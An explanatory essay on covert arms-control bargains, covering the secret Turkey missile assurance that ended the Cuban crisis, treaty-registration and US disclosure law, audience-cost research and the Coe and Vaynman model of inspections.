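# Covert and public arms-control bargains: how secret terms work, how they are checked, and what they cost when revealed

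## What a covert arms-control bargain is, and what the law says about it

A covert arms-control bargain is an agreement between states to limit, move or give up weapons, with at least one term deliberately kept secret from some other audience. The standard example is the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The Soviet Union publicly agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, and the United States publicly undertook not to invade the island. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, also privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months, so long as Moscow never described this as part of a deal. The missiles left Turkey in the spring of 1963. Congress, the NATO allies and the American public did not learn of the assurance for years.

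### Secret from whom

A bargain is covert if some audience doesn't know all its terms; the type of document matters less. In most of the famous secret treaties, that audience was an enemy or a victim. In August 1939 Britain and Poland published an agreement to help each other against attack by a "European power", and signed a secret protocol specifying that the power was Germany. *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson 2017) notes that a minister told the House of Commons in October 1939 that German aggression was the main concern, yet the government kept the protocol secret until 1945. The German–Soviet pact of August 1939 also had a secret protocol, which divided Poland and the Baltic states into spheres of influence.

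Arms control differs because the rival helped negotiate the terms, so the people unaware of them are usually on the negotiators' own side.

Secret terms are often hidden from voters. When Theodore Roosevelt's administration wanted Japan to restrict emigration to the United States, it first proposed a treaty for the Senate to approve. A treaty would have exposed the Japanese government to criticism at home for surrendering rights it already held, so the two governments put the arrangement into a long series of diplomatic letters. Terms can also be hidden from legislators. In December 1920 the British Treasury was anxious about having to register arrangements "not even published to our own Parliament".

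Leaders may also keep a covert bargain from allies and parts of their own government. At Sèvres in October 1956, Britain, France and Israel signed a protocol setting out their plan for war against Egypt, and did not tell the United States. Nobody consulted the British attorney-general or the Foreign Office's legal advisers beforehand. Prime Minister Eden had the British copies destroyed and asked the French, without success, to destroy theirs.

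Exposure is the moment when the people from whom the parties hid a term learn of it. Each audience has its own way to punish the parties. A legislature can refuse money or consent, and an ally can start to doubt every other guarantee it holds.

### Forms, from the most hidden to the most open

A secret treaty is a written, legally binding agreement whose parties conceal its text and often its existence. France made a secret defence accord with newly independent Cameroon in November 1960. French officials reasoned that Cameroon could ratify it without a parliamentary vote because it was not a "treaty" under the Cameroonian constitution.

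A side agreement is a separate document or promise that adds to or alters a published one. Britain and the United States published their 1966 agreement on the military use of the British Indian Ocean Territory, which includes Diego Garcia, but kept an accompanying exchange secret. The exchange drew heavy criticism when it came to light in the 1970s. Side agreements can be harder to find than wholly secret treaties, because readers who have seen the public text have less reason to keep looking.

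In an unwritten understanding, the parties commit themselves orally, without an agreed text, and may or may not announce the commitment later. Robert Kennedy's assurance took this form. No signed paper can leak, but the parties also lack agreed wording to settle a dispute, and each side's notes may record a different promise.

Real cases can be hard to classify. In 1927 Britain and Italy reached a written understanding about the Red Sea, and Foreign Office officials disagreed about whether it was an international engagement or a "gentlemen's agreement" without legal force. Ten years later Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, told the Commons the substance of the British side, that no great power should establish itself on the sea's eastern shore. But the Foreign Office went on concealing that written terms existed. Donaldson writes in her introduction, reprinted at length in the blog post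 *States and Secret Treaties* (barnoldlaw, 2017), that governments assemble whole sets of related texts in this way and sometimes deliberately keep their legal status ambiguous.

Talks can be secret even when the resulting terms are public. Negotiators meet privately, often through a back channel (a line of negotiation that bypasses the officials normally responsible), and then publish what they agreed. American and Iranian officials, for example, met secretly in Oman in 2013 before the public interim nuclear agreement that November. Nearly every serious negotiation has a private phase, because a delegation will make very few concessions if it must defend each one the day it makes it. Legislators and allies can read published terms and object to them, but they cannot do this while the terms stay secret, so secret terms need a separate justification from secret talks.

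Openly declared parallel restraint involves the least secrecy. Each side announces what it will do without signing an agreement. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in American short-range nuclear weapons and invited the Soviet Union to match them. Mikhail Gorbachev announced cuts of his own eight days later. Such restraint has no treaty text, but it is not a covert bargain because its terms are public.

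### Checking a term that outsiders do not know

Verification is how one party judges whether the other is keeping the agreement. A state can do some of this without entering its rival's territory by using its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which are known as national technical means. These work well on objects that are large, few and slow to move, such as missile silos or submarines under construction, but badly on whatever happens under a roof, so a satellite cannot count the warheads in a bunker.

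On-site inspection fills part of that gap by sending people or instruments into the other party's facilities to count, measure and seal. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors permanently monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at an American plant.

Neither method depends on what the public knows. A party to a secret term knows what to look for, and an empty launch site looks the same from above whatever explanation the other government gave for emptying it. Moscow could watch for the removal of the missiles from Turkey even though no newspaper had reported the promise. That promise was easy to check because it involved a single visible act with a rough deadline. A promise never to build or test something is harder to check, whether the promise is secret or public.

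Secrecy limits how a bargain can be checked. Inspectors need rights of access, visas, a budget and plant managers who know why they are there, all of which are hard to conceal. An inspecting agency can keep the details of its access confidential, but it can hardly hide the fact that it is inspecting. Secret terms therefore suit weapons that a state can watch from outside. They also get no help from third parties, because a journalist or an allied intelligence service that sees a violation does not know that it is one.

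### International law: a duty to publish with a weak sanction

In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson made "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" the first of his Fourteen Points for ending the First World War. The phrase called for both open terms and open talks, but only open terms became law. Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which would publish it, and provided that "no such treaty or international engagement shall be binding until so registered." Donaldson traces the rule that unregistered treaties would not bind to Wilson himself, whose legal adviser had proposed publicity and whose secretary of state had added registration.

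The sanction weakened soon after its first test. France and Belgium concluded a military accord in September 1920 and registered only their letters approving it. Sir Eric Drummond, the League's secretary-general, concluded that the secretariat had to assume that the accord was consistent with the Covenant and "rely on the pledged word of France and Belgium". The following year a committee of jurists interpreted Article 18 narrowly. In their view, the parties' consent created a contract that no party could escape unilaterally, and failure to register only suspended the duty to perform it. They proposed an amendment with a milder penalty, a bar on invoking an unregistered treaty before League bodies or the League's court. Supporters of the original wording postponed the amendment in 1921 and again in 1922, but practice moved closer to the jurists' view. The court decided at least two matters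 arising under unregistered treaties, though in both cases the League already knew the texts and at least one party was not a member.

The drafters of the United Nations Charter adopted the milder penalty in 1945. Article 102 requires members to register every treaty and international agreement as soon as possible. A party to an unregistered one may not invoke it before any organ of the United Nations, including the International Court of Justice. Donaldson points out two odd results of reading the rule literally. A state outside an unregistered treaty could invoke it before the Court when a party could not, and a party barred from the Court could still go to an arbitral tribunal.

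The Court has not applied Article 102 strictly. It has referred to unregistered treaties in several cases without mentioning the article, and in a 1994 dispute between Qatar and Bahrain it held that late registration or none did not show that the parties had not intended to be bound. Registration is also weak evidence that an instrument is a treaty, since the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat* disclaims any judgement on the nature of the instruments that states submit. Donaldson estimates, very roughly, that half of all treaties are registered, and attributes much of the shortfall to overstretched ministries. The penalty for not registering does little to deter hidden arms-control terms, because governments that conceal a promise from their own parliaments do not expect to invoke it before the Court.

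Her wider history of British, French and American practice is evidence against the assumption that liberal democracies have simply grown more open. Officials tried hard to honour the duty to publish, but they also fought to keep a way to make binding secret commitments. Their reasons included military and commercial advantage, currency stability and fear of opposition from voters, colonies or allies. Some wanted to hide that one state had accepted an inferior position. A few came to doubt the case made against secrecy in 1919, because secrecy sometimes seemed vital to keeping the peace.

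In a response to Donaldson, the international lawyer Danae Azaria argues that most of international law applies whether or not a treaty is public, according to the summary by Ashley Deeks (2018) in *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson*. An unregistered treaty still binds, secrecy does not generally invalidate a state's consent, and a secret treaty may even be used to interpret a public one. A state whose partner breaks a secret obligation can turn to tribunals outside the United Nations or take countermeasures, which means suspending some obligation of its own in order to push the partner back into compliance. Azaria therefore sees in secret treaties a faith in enforcement by the states themselves, whereas Donaldson had suggested that they might show a faith in legal obligation alone.

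Azaria is persuasive on validity. Enforcement through a tribunal looks weak, because bringing a claim would tend to make public the treaty that the parties wanted to hide. Countermeasures are more plausible because the injured state can take them quietly, but a state that sees its rival cheating on an arms limit will probably resume building with or without a legal justification. Azaria's argument also covers only promises that the parties meant to be legally binding, and many hidden bargains were political assurances. The evidence is also lopsided. Deeks, who has defended a limited use of secret agreements, observes in *Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* (2018) that the United States is very likely overrepresented among the states that make them, and that its active press has exposed more of them.

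### American law: telling Congress, and limits on disarmament

The US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate for a treaty, but presidents also make executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without that vote. In 1969 and 1970 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on security commitments abroad, including base rights in Spain, where suspicion and misunderstanding of earlier dealings complicated the talks. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, updated in September 2026, describes the concern at the time that presidents were bypassing the Senate, sometimes without Congress knowing. In response, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force, but it did not give Congress a veto.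 Amendments in 1977 and 1978 required other agencies to send their agreements to the State Department and officials to put oral agreements into writing.

Congress rewrote the Act in 2022. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, bears directly on covert bargains:

- Each month the secretary of state must send new agreements to the party leaders of both houses and to the two foreign-affairs committees, if necessary with a classified annex.
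- The "text" of an agreement includes any side letter or side agreement that the parties made in conjunction with it, and the Act tells readers to construe that link liberally.
- The department must publish agreements within 120 days of their entry into force, but not those that contain classified information or address military operations.

A president who obeys the Act can therefore hide a binding term from the public and allies, but not from the leaders of Congress.

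The 2022 amendment also extended the Act to non-binding instruments for the first time. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. The State Department has reported the Islamabad memorandum, which the United States and Iran signed in June 2026, as a qualifying non-binding instrument. The Act has two gaps. It excludes non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It also expressly requires oral commitments to be written down only if they are international agreements, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court might conclude that oral non-binding commitments are exempt. The Act might therefore still not cover a spoken assurance like Robert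 Kennedy's, which was arguably never meant to be legally binding.

Compliance is also uneven. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that it report more promptly and completely. On 31 August a federal court allowed the publisher of *Lawfare*, a national-security publication, to proceed with a suit over late and missing texts.

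A separate statute, 22 U.S.C. 2573, limits what a president may promise. It bars any action under any Act that would "obligate" the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner," except through a treaty or further legislation by Congress. The rule dates from 1961, but Congress added the words about military significance only in 1994. A president can still argue that a political assurance does not "obligate" the United States, that a small cut is not militarily significant, or that he is relying on constitutional powers and so is not acting under an Act.

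The older, stricter wording, which covered any obligation to "disarm or to reduce or to limit" American forces, had been law for a year when Robert Kennedy gave his assurance about the missiles in Turkey. President Kennedy did not seek a treaty or statute for it. He could have argued that moving missiles out of one country did not reduce the armaments of the United States, and that a spoken assurance with no agreed text did not bind the country.

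## Why leaders hide concessions, and what hiding them costs in enforcement

A leader who settles with a rival has to satisfy people on both sides of the border. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at the first level, and at the second each needs approval from a home audience, which may be a legislature, a governing party, the army or the voters. Putnam called the set of agreements a home audience would accept its "win-set". Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

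Agreement is easier when a leader has a wide win-set, meaning that the home audience would accept many possible deals, but the other side can then ask for more. A negotiator who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a term has a good reason to refuse it. If both win-sets are narrow, however, there may be no terms that both home audiences would accept, even when the two leaders would be content with the same deal. Leaders can get around this by keeping a term secret. They agree on one package and show the home audience another, as Kennedy did in 1962 when he left the removal of U.S. missiles from Turkey out of the public settlement.

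Putnam also distinguished leaders who choose to break an agreement from leaders who cannot deliver because people at home refuse. Hiding a term postpones the risk of refusal without removing it. Someone still has to move the missiles or leave the weapon unbuilt, and a general or a budget committee that never heard of the promise may prevent this.

### The price of being seen to back down

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for visibly backing down or breaking a commitment. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The damage from backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. That makes a public threat informative, because a leader who did not mean it would be risking this damage for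 nothing. The growing damage can also trap a leader who was not willing to fight at the start, and if both leaders become trapped, they may go to war.

Fearon distinguished this cost from the loss of conceding the issue itself, which is the same whenever the concession comes. A leader thinking about hiding a concession may face both, because voters may dislike the concession and also dislike that the leader had ruled it out a week earlier.

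In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to produce the first direct evidence of audience costs. Americans read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back but then did nothing. The United States did not intervene in either version, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat.

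Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared how much backing down would hurt a leader with how much going to war would, and a threat is believable only if backing down would hurt more. Their two large survey experiments measured presidential approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran theirs during the 2016 presidential transition and found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump, so partisanship alone does not explain the effect.

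*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats in International Crises* used a different design, in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in crises whose features varied at random. Both public and private threats made the country seem more likely to stand firm. Public threats did so more, but the effects were small, and ordinary Americans may judge threats differently from the foreign officials who receive them.

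Most researchers who have looked for audience costs in real crises have ended up doubtful about them. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and found hardly any evidence of audience costs. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to bind themselves, usually leaving the time, place or nature of the response vague. When they backed down, they could point to changed circumstances. For example, the Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there after all. Snyder and Borghard also found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

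They also re-examined a favourite example of the theory's supporters, the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda on the Nile. The British public and much of the cabinet were already demanding firmness before the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his hard-line correspondence, which appeared to make it harder for him to back down. According to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*, a 2012 analysis of a dozen great-power crises by the historian Marc Trachtenberg similarly found no evidence of audience costs.

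Defenders of audience-cost theory reply that leaders who would be punished most for bluffing avoid it, so the largest audience costs never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard accept that this selection happens but think the reply goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can study what happened to them. They also suspect that Tomz's survey made the broken threat more prominent than news coverage would. They cite another experiment, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could explain the retreat by citing new information.

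These doubts weaken the case for using public promises to bind leaders more than they weaken the case for hiding concessions. Snyder and Borghard argue that voters care about the substance of policy and about national honour, whatever the leader said beforehand. A leader with a hawkish public would therefore still lose support over an unpopular concession, even if no one remembered the earlier threat. But if voters rarely punish inconsistency itself, making a promise public binds a leader less than Fearon's model implies, so less is lost by keeping it secret.

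### Settling behind closed doors

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, added a second home audience to the standard model. If only the threatening leader has voters, a public threat looks better than a private one because it is more credible. But the leader who receives the threat has voters too, and a public threat forces him to give way in front of them. A private threat commits its sender less, but it also humiliates its target less. Kurizaki shows that these effects can offset each other, so that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. He calls this secrecy efficient because it lets leaders avoid a war that neither side's interests justify.

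His example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, which an Anglo-American tribunal settled in 1903. Theodore Roosevelt privately conveyed that he was ready to use force, so the British government could accept a result close to the American claim without appearing to bow to a threat. The same reasoning applies to a concession made in return. If a rival's leader can give way only in exchange for something, and the other leader can offer it only in secret, a private concession may settle a crisis that a public one would prolong.

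Public bargaining also changes what negotiators say. In *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004), constituents are unsure whose interests their representative serves. If they can watch the talks, he has a reason to take an uncompromising line to prove his loyalty, even when he believes a compromise would serve them better. Openness helps constituents hold officials to account, but it encourages posturing. In the model from *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* (Fingleton and Raith 2001), negotiators who are bad at reading the other side bargain more aggressively in public so that their employers will think them good at it, which raises the chance of delay or breakdown.

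Neither argument justifies hidden terms on its own. In Fingleton and Raith's closed-door case, the employers see the final agreement but not the bargaining, so the result supports private talks followed by publication. Kurizaki's argument goes further, because the leader in his model benefits when voters never learn that he gave in.

Openness can also help the side that answers to a constituency. Perry and Samuelson (1994), in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, modelled talks in which constituents could end the bargaining after seeing an offer rejected. This risk made the other side less likely to reject offers, so the constituents' negotiator could ask for more than in closed talks.

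Archival evidence suggests that governments do listen to private messages. Katagiri and Min used computational methods to analyze records of White House deliberations. According to PoliSciData's summary, they found that precise private messages moved American assessments more than public statements did, and that material actions such as troop movements mattered more than either. They also warn that talks which begin between heads of government are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into posturing. But nobody has a full record of secret diplomacy, and Gill and Spirling observe that scholars cannot even say which topics diplomats discuss privately and which publicly. Any estimate of how often private settlements work therefore rests on the ones that later came to light.

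### A worked example

Suppose a settlement is worth 10 to a leader, counting lives saved, money and political standing. The concession it requires subtracts 3, and conceding in public subtracts another 9 because hawkish voters and nervous allies object. A public deal is then worth 10 − 3 − 9 = −2, so the leader refuses it, even though the concession itself is small.

If the leader hides the concession, he suffers political damage only if it is exposed. Let that damage be 12 instead of 9, because he also has to answer for the deception, and let q be the chance of exposure. The secret deal is then worth 10 − 3 − 12q, or 7 − 12q, so he accepts it if q is below 7/12, about 0.58. If the chance of exposure is one in five, the deal is worth 4.6 to him.

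Small yearly risks add up. With a 5% chance of exposure each year, q passes 0.58 in the eighteenth year. But a leader who expects to leave office in four years faces only about a 19% risk before then. He may therefore accept a deal whose eventual exposure will mostly harm his party, his successors or his country's alliances.

A secret deal can be worth less to the rival because it can't claim credit for the concession. Suppose the rival gives up 6 units of value in the settlement, gains 4 in security from the concession, and would gain 5 in prestige by announcing that it had forced the concession. A public deal is worth 4 + 5 − 6 = 3 to the rival, while a secret deal is worth 4 − 6 = −2. If the rival places no value on credit that arrives years later, it will ask for at least 2 more in substance to avoid a loss.

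If each extra unit hurts the leader as much as it helps the rival, his deal is now worth 5 − 12q, and he accepts only if q is below about 0.42. At a 5% yearly risk, q passes that level in the eleventh year instead of the eighteenth. So a rival that wants recognition will demand extra concessions for its silence, while one that mainly wants the weapons gone will ask for little. A rival with a lot to gain from publicity is also the most tempted to reveal the deal.

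### Enforcing a promise that nobody can mention

Voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they have never heard of, so Fearon's mechanism cannot make a secret promise credible. One other reason for a rival to believe it is that a government caught lying in private will find it harder to be believed later. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2011) reports Anne Sartori's argument that states try to keep a bargaining reputation, which gives their statements weight even when making them requires no sacrifice. This works best between governments that expect to need each other's word again soon.

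The injured side also has fewer ways to respond to a breach. A government that has denied making a deal cannot accuse its rival of breaking it without admitting that the denial was false. It can complain through the back channel, or retaliate and give the public another reason, but allies who do not know of the breach may see the retaliation as unprovoked and refuse to join. Even a government that is free to speak may hesitate because of a disclosure dilemma. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that revealing evidence of cheating may give other states less reason to comply or make the next violation harder to detect.

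Oral promises are also harder to keep after a change of government. A new leader may never learn of the promise, and officials who do not know about it can break it by accident, for instance by ordering equipment that the two sides had agreed to forgo. This is a bigger problem for a promise never to do something than for a promise to do one thing within a few months, which can be finished before anyone leaves office. After each election or reshuffle, new officials have to be told about the permanent promise, and each briefing adds another person who could reveal it.

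Secrecy partly offsets these losses because it lets the rival threaten to expose the deal. In the worked example, the leader loses 3 by keeping the promise and 12 if the deal is exposed. Once the rival has done its part, the leader gains by breaking the promise only if the chance that the rival would respond by disclosing the deal is below one in four. The leader may be able to make a similar threat if the rival's government has also told its own people or allies a false story. The threat of exposure can therefore enforce a secret bargain without a court or an angry electorate.

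The threat of disclosure often binds one side more than the other, because a government that controls its press has less to fear from exposure than one that faces voters. The threat ends once someone carries it out, and it can also end with a change of government. If the leader loses office to the opposition, the new government may be glad to see the deal exposed, and the rival can no longer threaten anyone with it. Leaders who put nothing in writing reduce the chance of a leak, but they also make a disclosure easier to deny, which weakens the threat that was supposed to make them keep the deal.

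The power to reveal secret terms can damage a bargain even when both sides are keeping it. A Tufts University report on a 2025 event about secret diplomacy warns that relying too heavily on secrecy invites strategic leaks, true or false, that disrupt negotiations. A rival might leak the terms to gain the prestige it gave up by keeping them secret, or threaten to leak them to extract another concession.

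### Inspections that reveal too much

The enforcement problems described so far come from hiding a bargain from people at home, but Coe and Vaynman study what rivals hide from each other. They ask why states so rarely agree to limit arms, even though both sides could save money and keep the same balance of power. A state could dispel its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

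Their model has two states. One may build new arms, and the other watches it. In each period the watching state either takes a costly step, such as war or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a settlement. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in arms. Investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when monitors are inside. The arming state complies if

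δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the two sides' combined savings from a deal, G is what the arming state gains from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and δ is a discount on the future. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance of losing it after cheating. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The transparency requirement is the smallest τ that satisfies the inequality.

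In an invented example that ignores the discount, S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 20% chance of success in each period, the temptation is 9, and deterring the programme requires monitors to catch about 31% of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 40%, the temptation rises to 19 and monitors need to catch about 92%, so states that can build a weapon quickly need much closer monitoring.

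A deal also has to meet a security requirement. The watching state must not learn so much from its access that it would do better to attack, or to build arms against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal. This sets a ceiling on τ. If the ceiling in the example were 60%, the slower programme would allow a deal at any level of access between 31% and 60%. With the faster programme, no level of access would satisfy both sides. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm.

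They test the model on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies and newspapers could follow the work, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on either would have required intrusive checks. Britain resisted such checks. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

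The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's launchers without entering its territory. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept such access to its own plants. Negotiators settled on narrower access, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

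The third case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Most American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons.

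Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence for Saddam's motives, but the claim about the war is weaker, because a government already trying to remove him might not have settled for proof that he was disarmed. They also calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this figure does not show how much of that spending a better inspection system would have saved.

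An older school blamed domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks object because the inspections on offer are too weak, and that these are weak because stronger ones would be dangerous. Their explanation fits the talks on intermediate-range missiles well, but it fits less well when leaders reject an easily verified concession because they cannot risk being seen to make it, as in the worked example.

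### Secrets from a rival and secrets from voters

In Coe and Vaynman's cases, a state hides a missile's design, or the fact that its arsenal is empty, from foreign governments. In a covert bargain, the rival knows the terms but voters, legislators or allies do not. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Keeping a concession out of the newspapers spares a leader the 9 points of political damage in the example, but the rival's engineers still learn just as much from inspecting a missile factory. A sensor that recognises only banned missiles protects the factory's other secrets, but it does not help a leader who cannot risk being seen to concede.

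Because inspectors are hard to hide, a leader who wants to keep a term from voters is mostly limited to what Coe and Vaynman call closed deals, which each side can check with its own intelligence. In the 1920s, a secret limit would have been workable for battleships but not for reserve soldiers. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else confidential. That would ease the problem between rivals if both trusted the monitor, but its staff would have to know the terms, and each additional person who knows them raises q.

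## The secret missile trade that ended the Cuban crisis, 1962–1963

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union had secretly installed nuclear missiles in Cuba. He ordered a naval blockade of the island, which his administration called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. The United States also had nuclear missiles close to Soviet territory. It had stationed 45 intermediate-range Jupiters with two NATO allies, 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey.

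### Two Soviet offers and one public answer

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made Kennedy two different offers within a day. In his private letter of 26 October, which reached Washington as a *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he proposed that Soviet ships stop carrying arms to Cuba and that the United States promise not to invade the island or support anyone else who tried. He wrote that Soviet military specialists would then have no reason to stay. He did not explicitly promise to remove the missiles, but officials in Washington took that to be the offer. The letter did not mention Turkey.

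By the next morning Khrushchev wanted more, and in a public letter, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he offered to take the missiles out of Cuba if the United States took its own out of Turkey. Moscow would pledge not to invade Turkey, and Washington would make the same pledge about Cuba. Inspectors trusted by the UN Security Council would then carry out on-site inspections in both countries, if their governments allowed it.

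An open trade on these terms would have been simple to check, but Kennedy could not easily accept it. NATO had formally approved the missiles in Turkey, the Turkish government valued them, and Khrushchev had made his demand publicly. That same Saturday, air defences in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, and Kennedy came under growing pressure to bomb or invade.

Kennedy answered the letter of 26 October and put the other letter aside. He released his answer, the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), to the press that evening. Under its terms, the Soviet Union would remove its weapons under UN observation and supervision. Once the UN arrangements were in place, the United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion. On Turkey, Kennedy said only that a settlement would make it possible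 to work on "other armaments" later, in consultation with allies.

The hidden term came out of a smaller meeting in the Oval Office that evening, which McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described in a memoir that the National Security Archive reprints in part. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested telling Khrushchev orally that there could be no deal over the missiles in Turkey, but that the president was determined to get them out and would do so once the crisis was over. Everyone present agreed to tell nobody outside the room. They also wanted Moscow to know that any Soviet mention of the assurance would void it. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, later explained that Khrushchev would find it easier to retreat if he could tell his colleagues in the Presidium, the Soviet ruling body, that the missiles in Turkey were coming out too.

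### What Robert Kennedy told the ambassador

Robert Kennedy met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, at the Justice Department at 7.45 that evening. They talked alone and reported the conversation very differently. Dobrynin sent his account to Moscow the same night in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962). Robert Kennedy wrote his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) three days later. His memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, contains another version.

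| | Robert Kennedy's memorandum | *Thirteen Days* | Dobrynin's cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Turkey | No quid pro quo; a decision for NATO | No quid pro quo, but the president had long wanted them out | No insurmountable difficulty, if Turkey is the only obstacle |
| Timing | "Four or five months", in a passage later crossed out by hand | "Within a short time" after the crisis | Four to five months |
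| Soviet answer | Needed by the next day; "not an ultimatum" but a statement of fact | Needed by the next day; not an ultimatum but a statement of fact | Wanted the next day if possible; a request and not an ultimatum |
| Price of the no-invasion pledge | Removal of the weapons, and an end to Cuban subversion in Latin America | As in the president's letter | A halt to work on the bases, and international measures to make the weapons unusable |
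| Secrecy | No mention | No mention | Extremely confidential; only two or three people know besides the Kennedy brothers |

Dobrynin's cable is better evidence than Robert Kennedy's memorandum to Rusk. Dobrynin wrote it within hours, for superiors who had to decide at once and would soon have found out if he had invented a concession. Rusk had proposed the assurance himself and did not need an account of it. Robert Kennedy even noted in the memorandum that he had mentioned four or five months "per your instructions". Since he was denying a deal to a man who knew about it, he most likely wrote the memorandum for the files. Sorensen, who edited *Thirteen Days*, later admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been explicit about the deal.

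Rusk continued to describe the message as only information, though that label hardly affected what each side had to do. In his memoir he recalled telephoning Robert Kennedy to stress that it should not become a public pledge, but Robert Kennedy was already sitting with Dobrynin and had talked to him.

Robert Kennedy also combined a threat with an appeal for help. According to Dobrynin, he said that the United States was determined to get rid of the bases, by bombing them if necessary, and that the Soviet Union would "undoubtedly" hit back somewhere in Europe. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, in a commentary that the National Security Archive also reprints, find it strange that he admitted the Soviets would retaliate, because this made an American attack look more dangerous and so less likely. They infer that he was trying to enlist Soviet cooperation as well as apply pressure. Kennedy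 also said that some generals were "itching for a fight". In his memoirs, Khrushchev turned this into a warning that the army might overthrow the president. Rusk dismissed that version as either a misunderstanding or a deliberate distortion.

### The letter that Robert Kennedy handed back

On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he had ordered the missiles dismantled and shipped home, without mentioning Turkey. He explained the omission privately the same day in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He wrote that he had left Turkey out because of the wish Robert Kennedy had conveyed, but that his public proposals "took into account" the president's agreement to resolve the matter of the Turkish bases. If the Americans had kept this letter or answered it, the oral assurance would have become a written trade.

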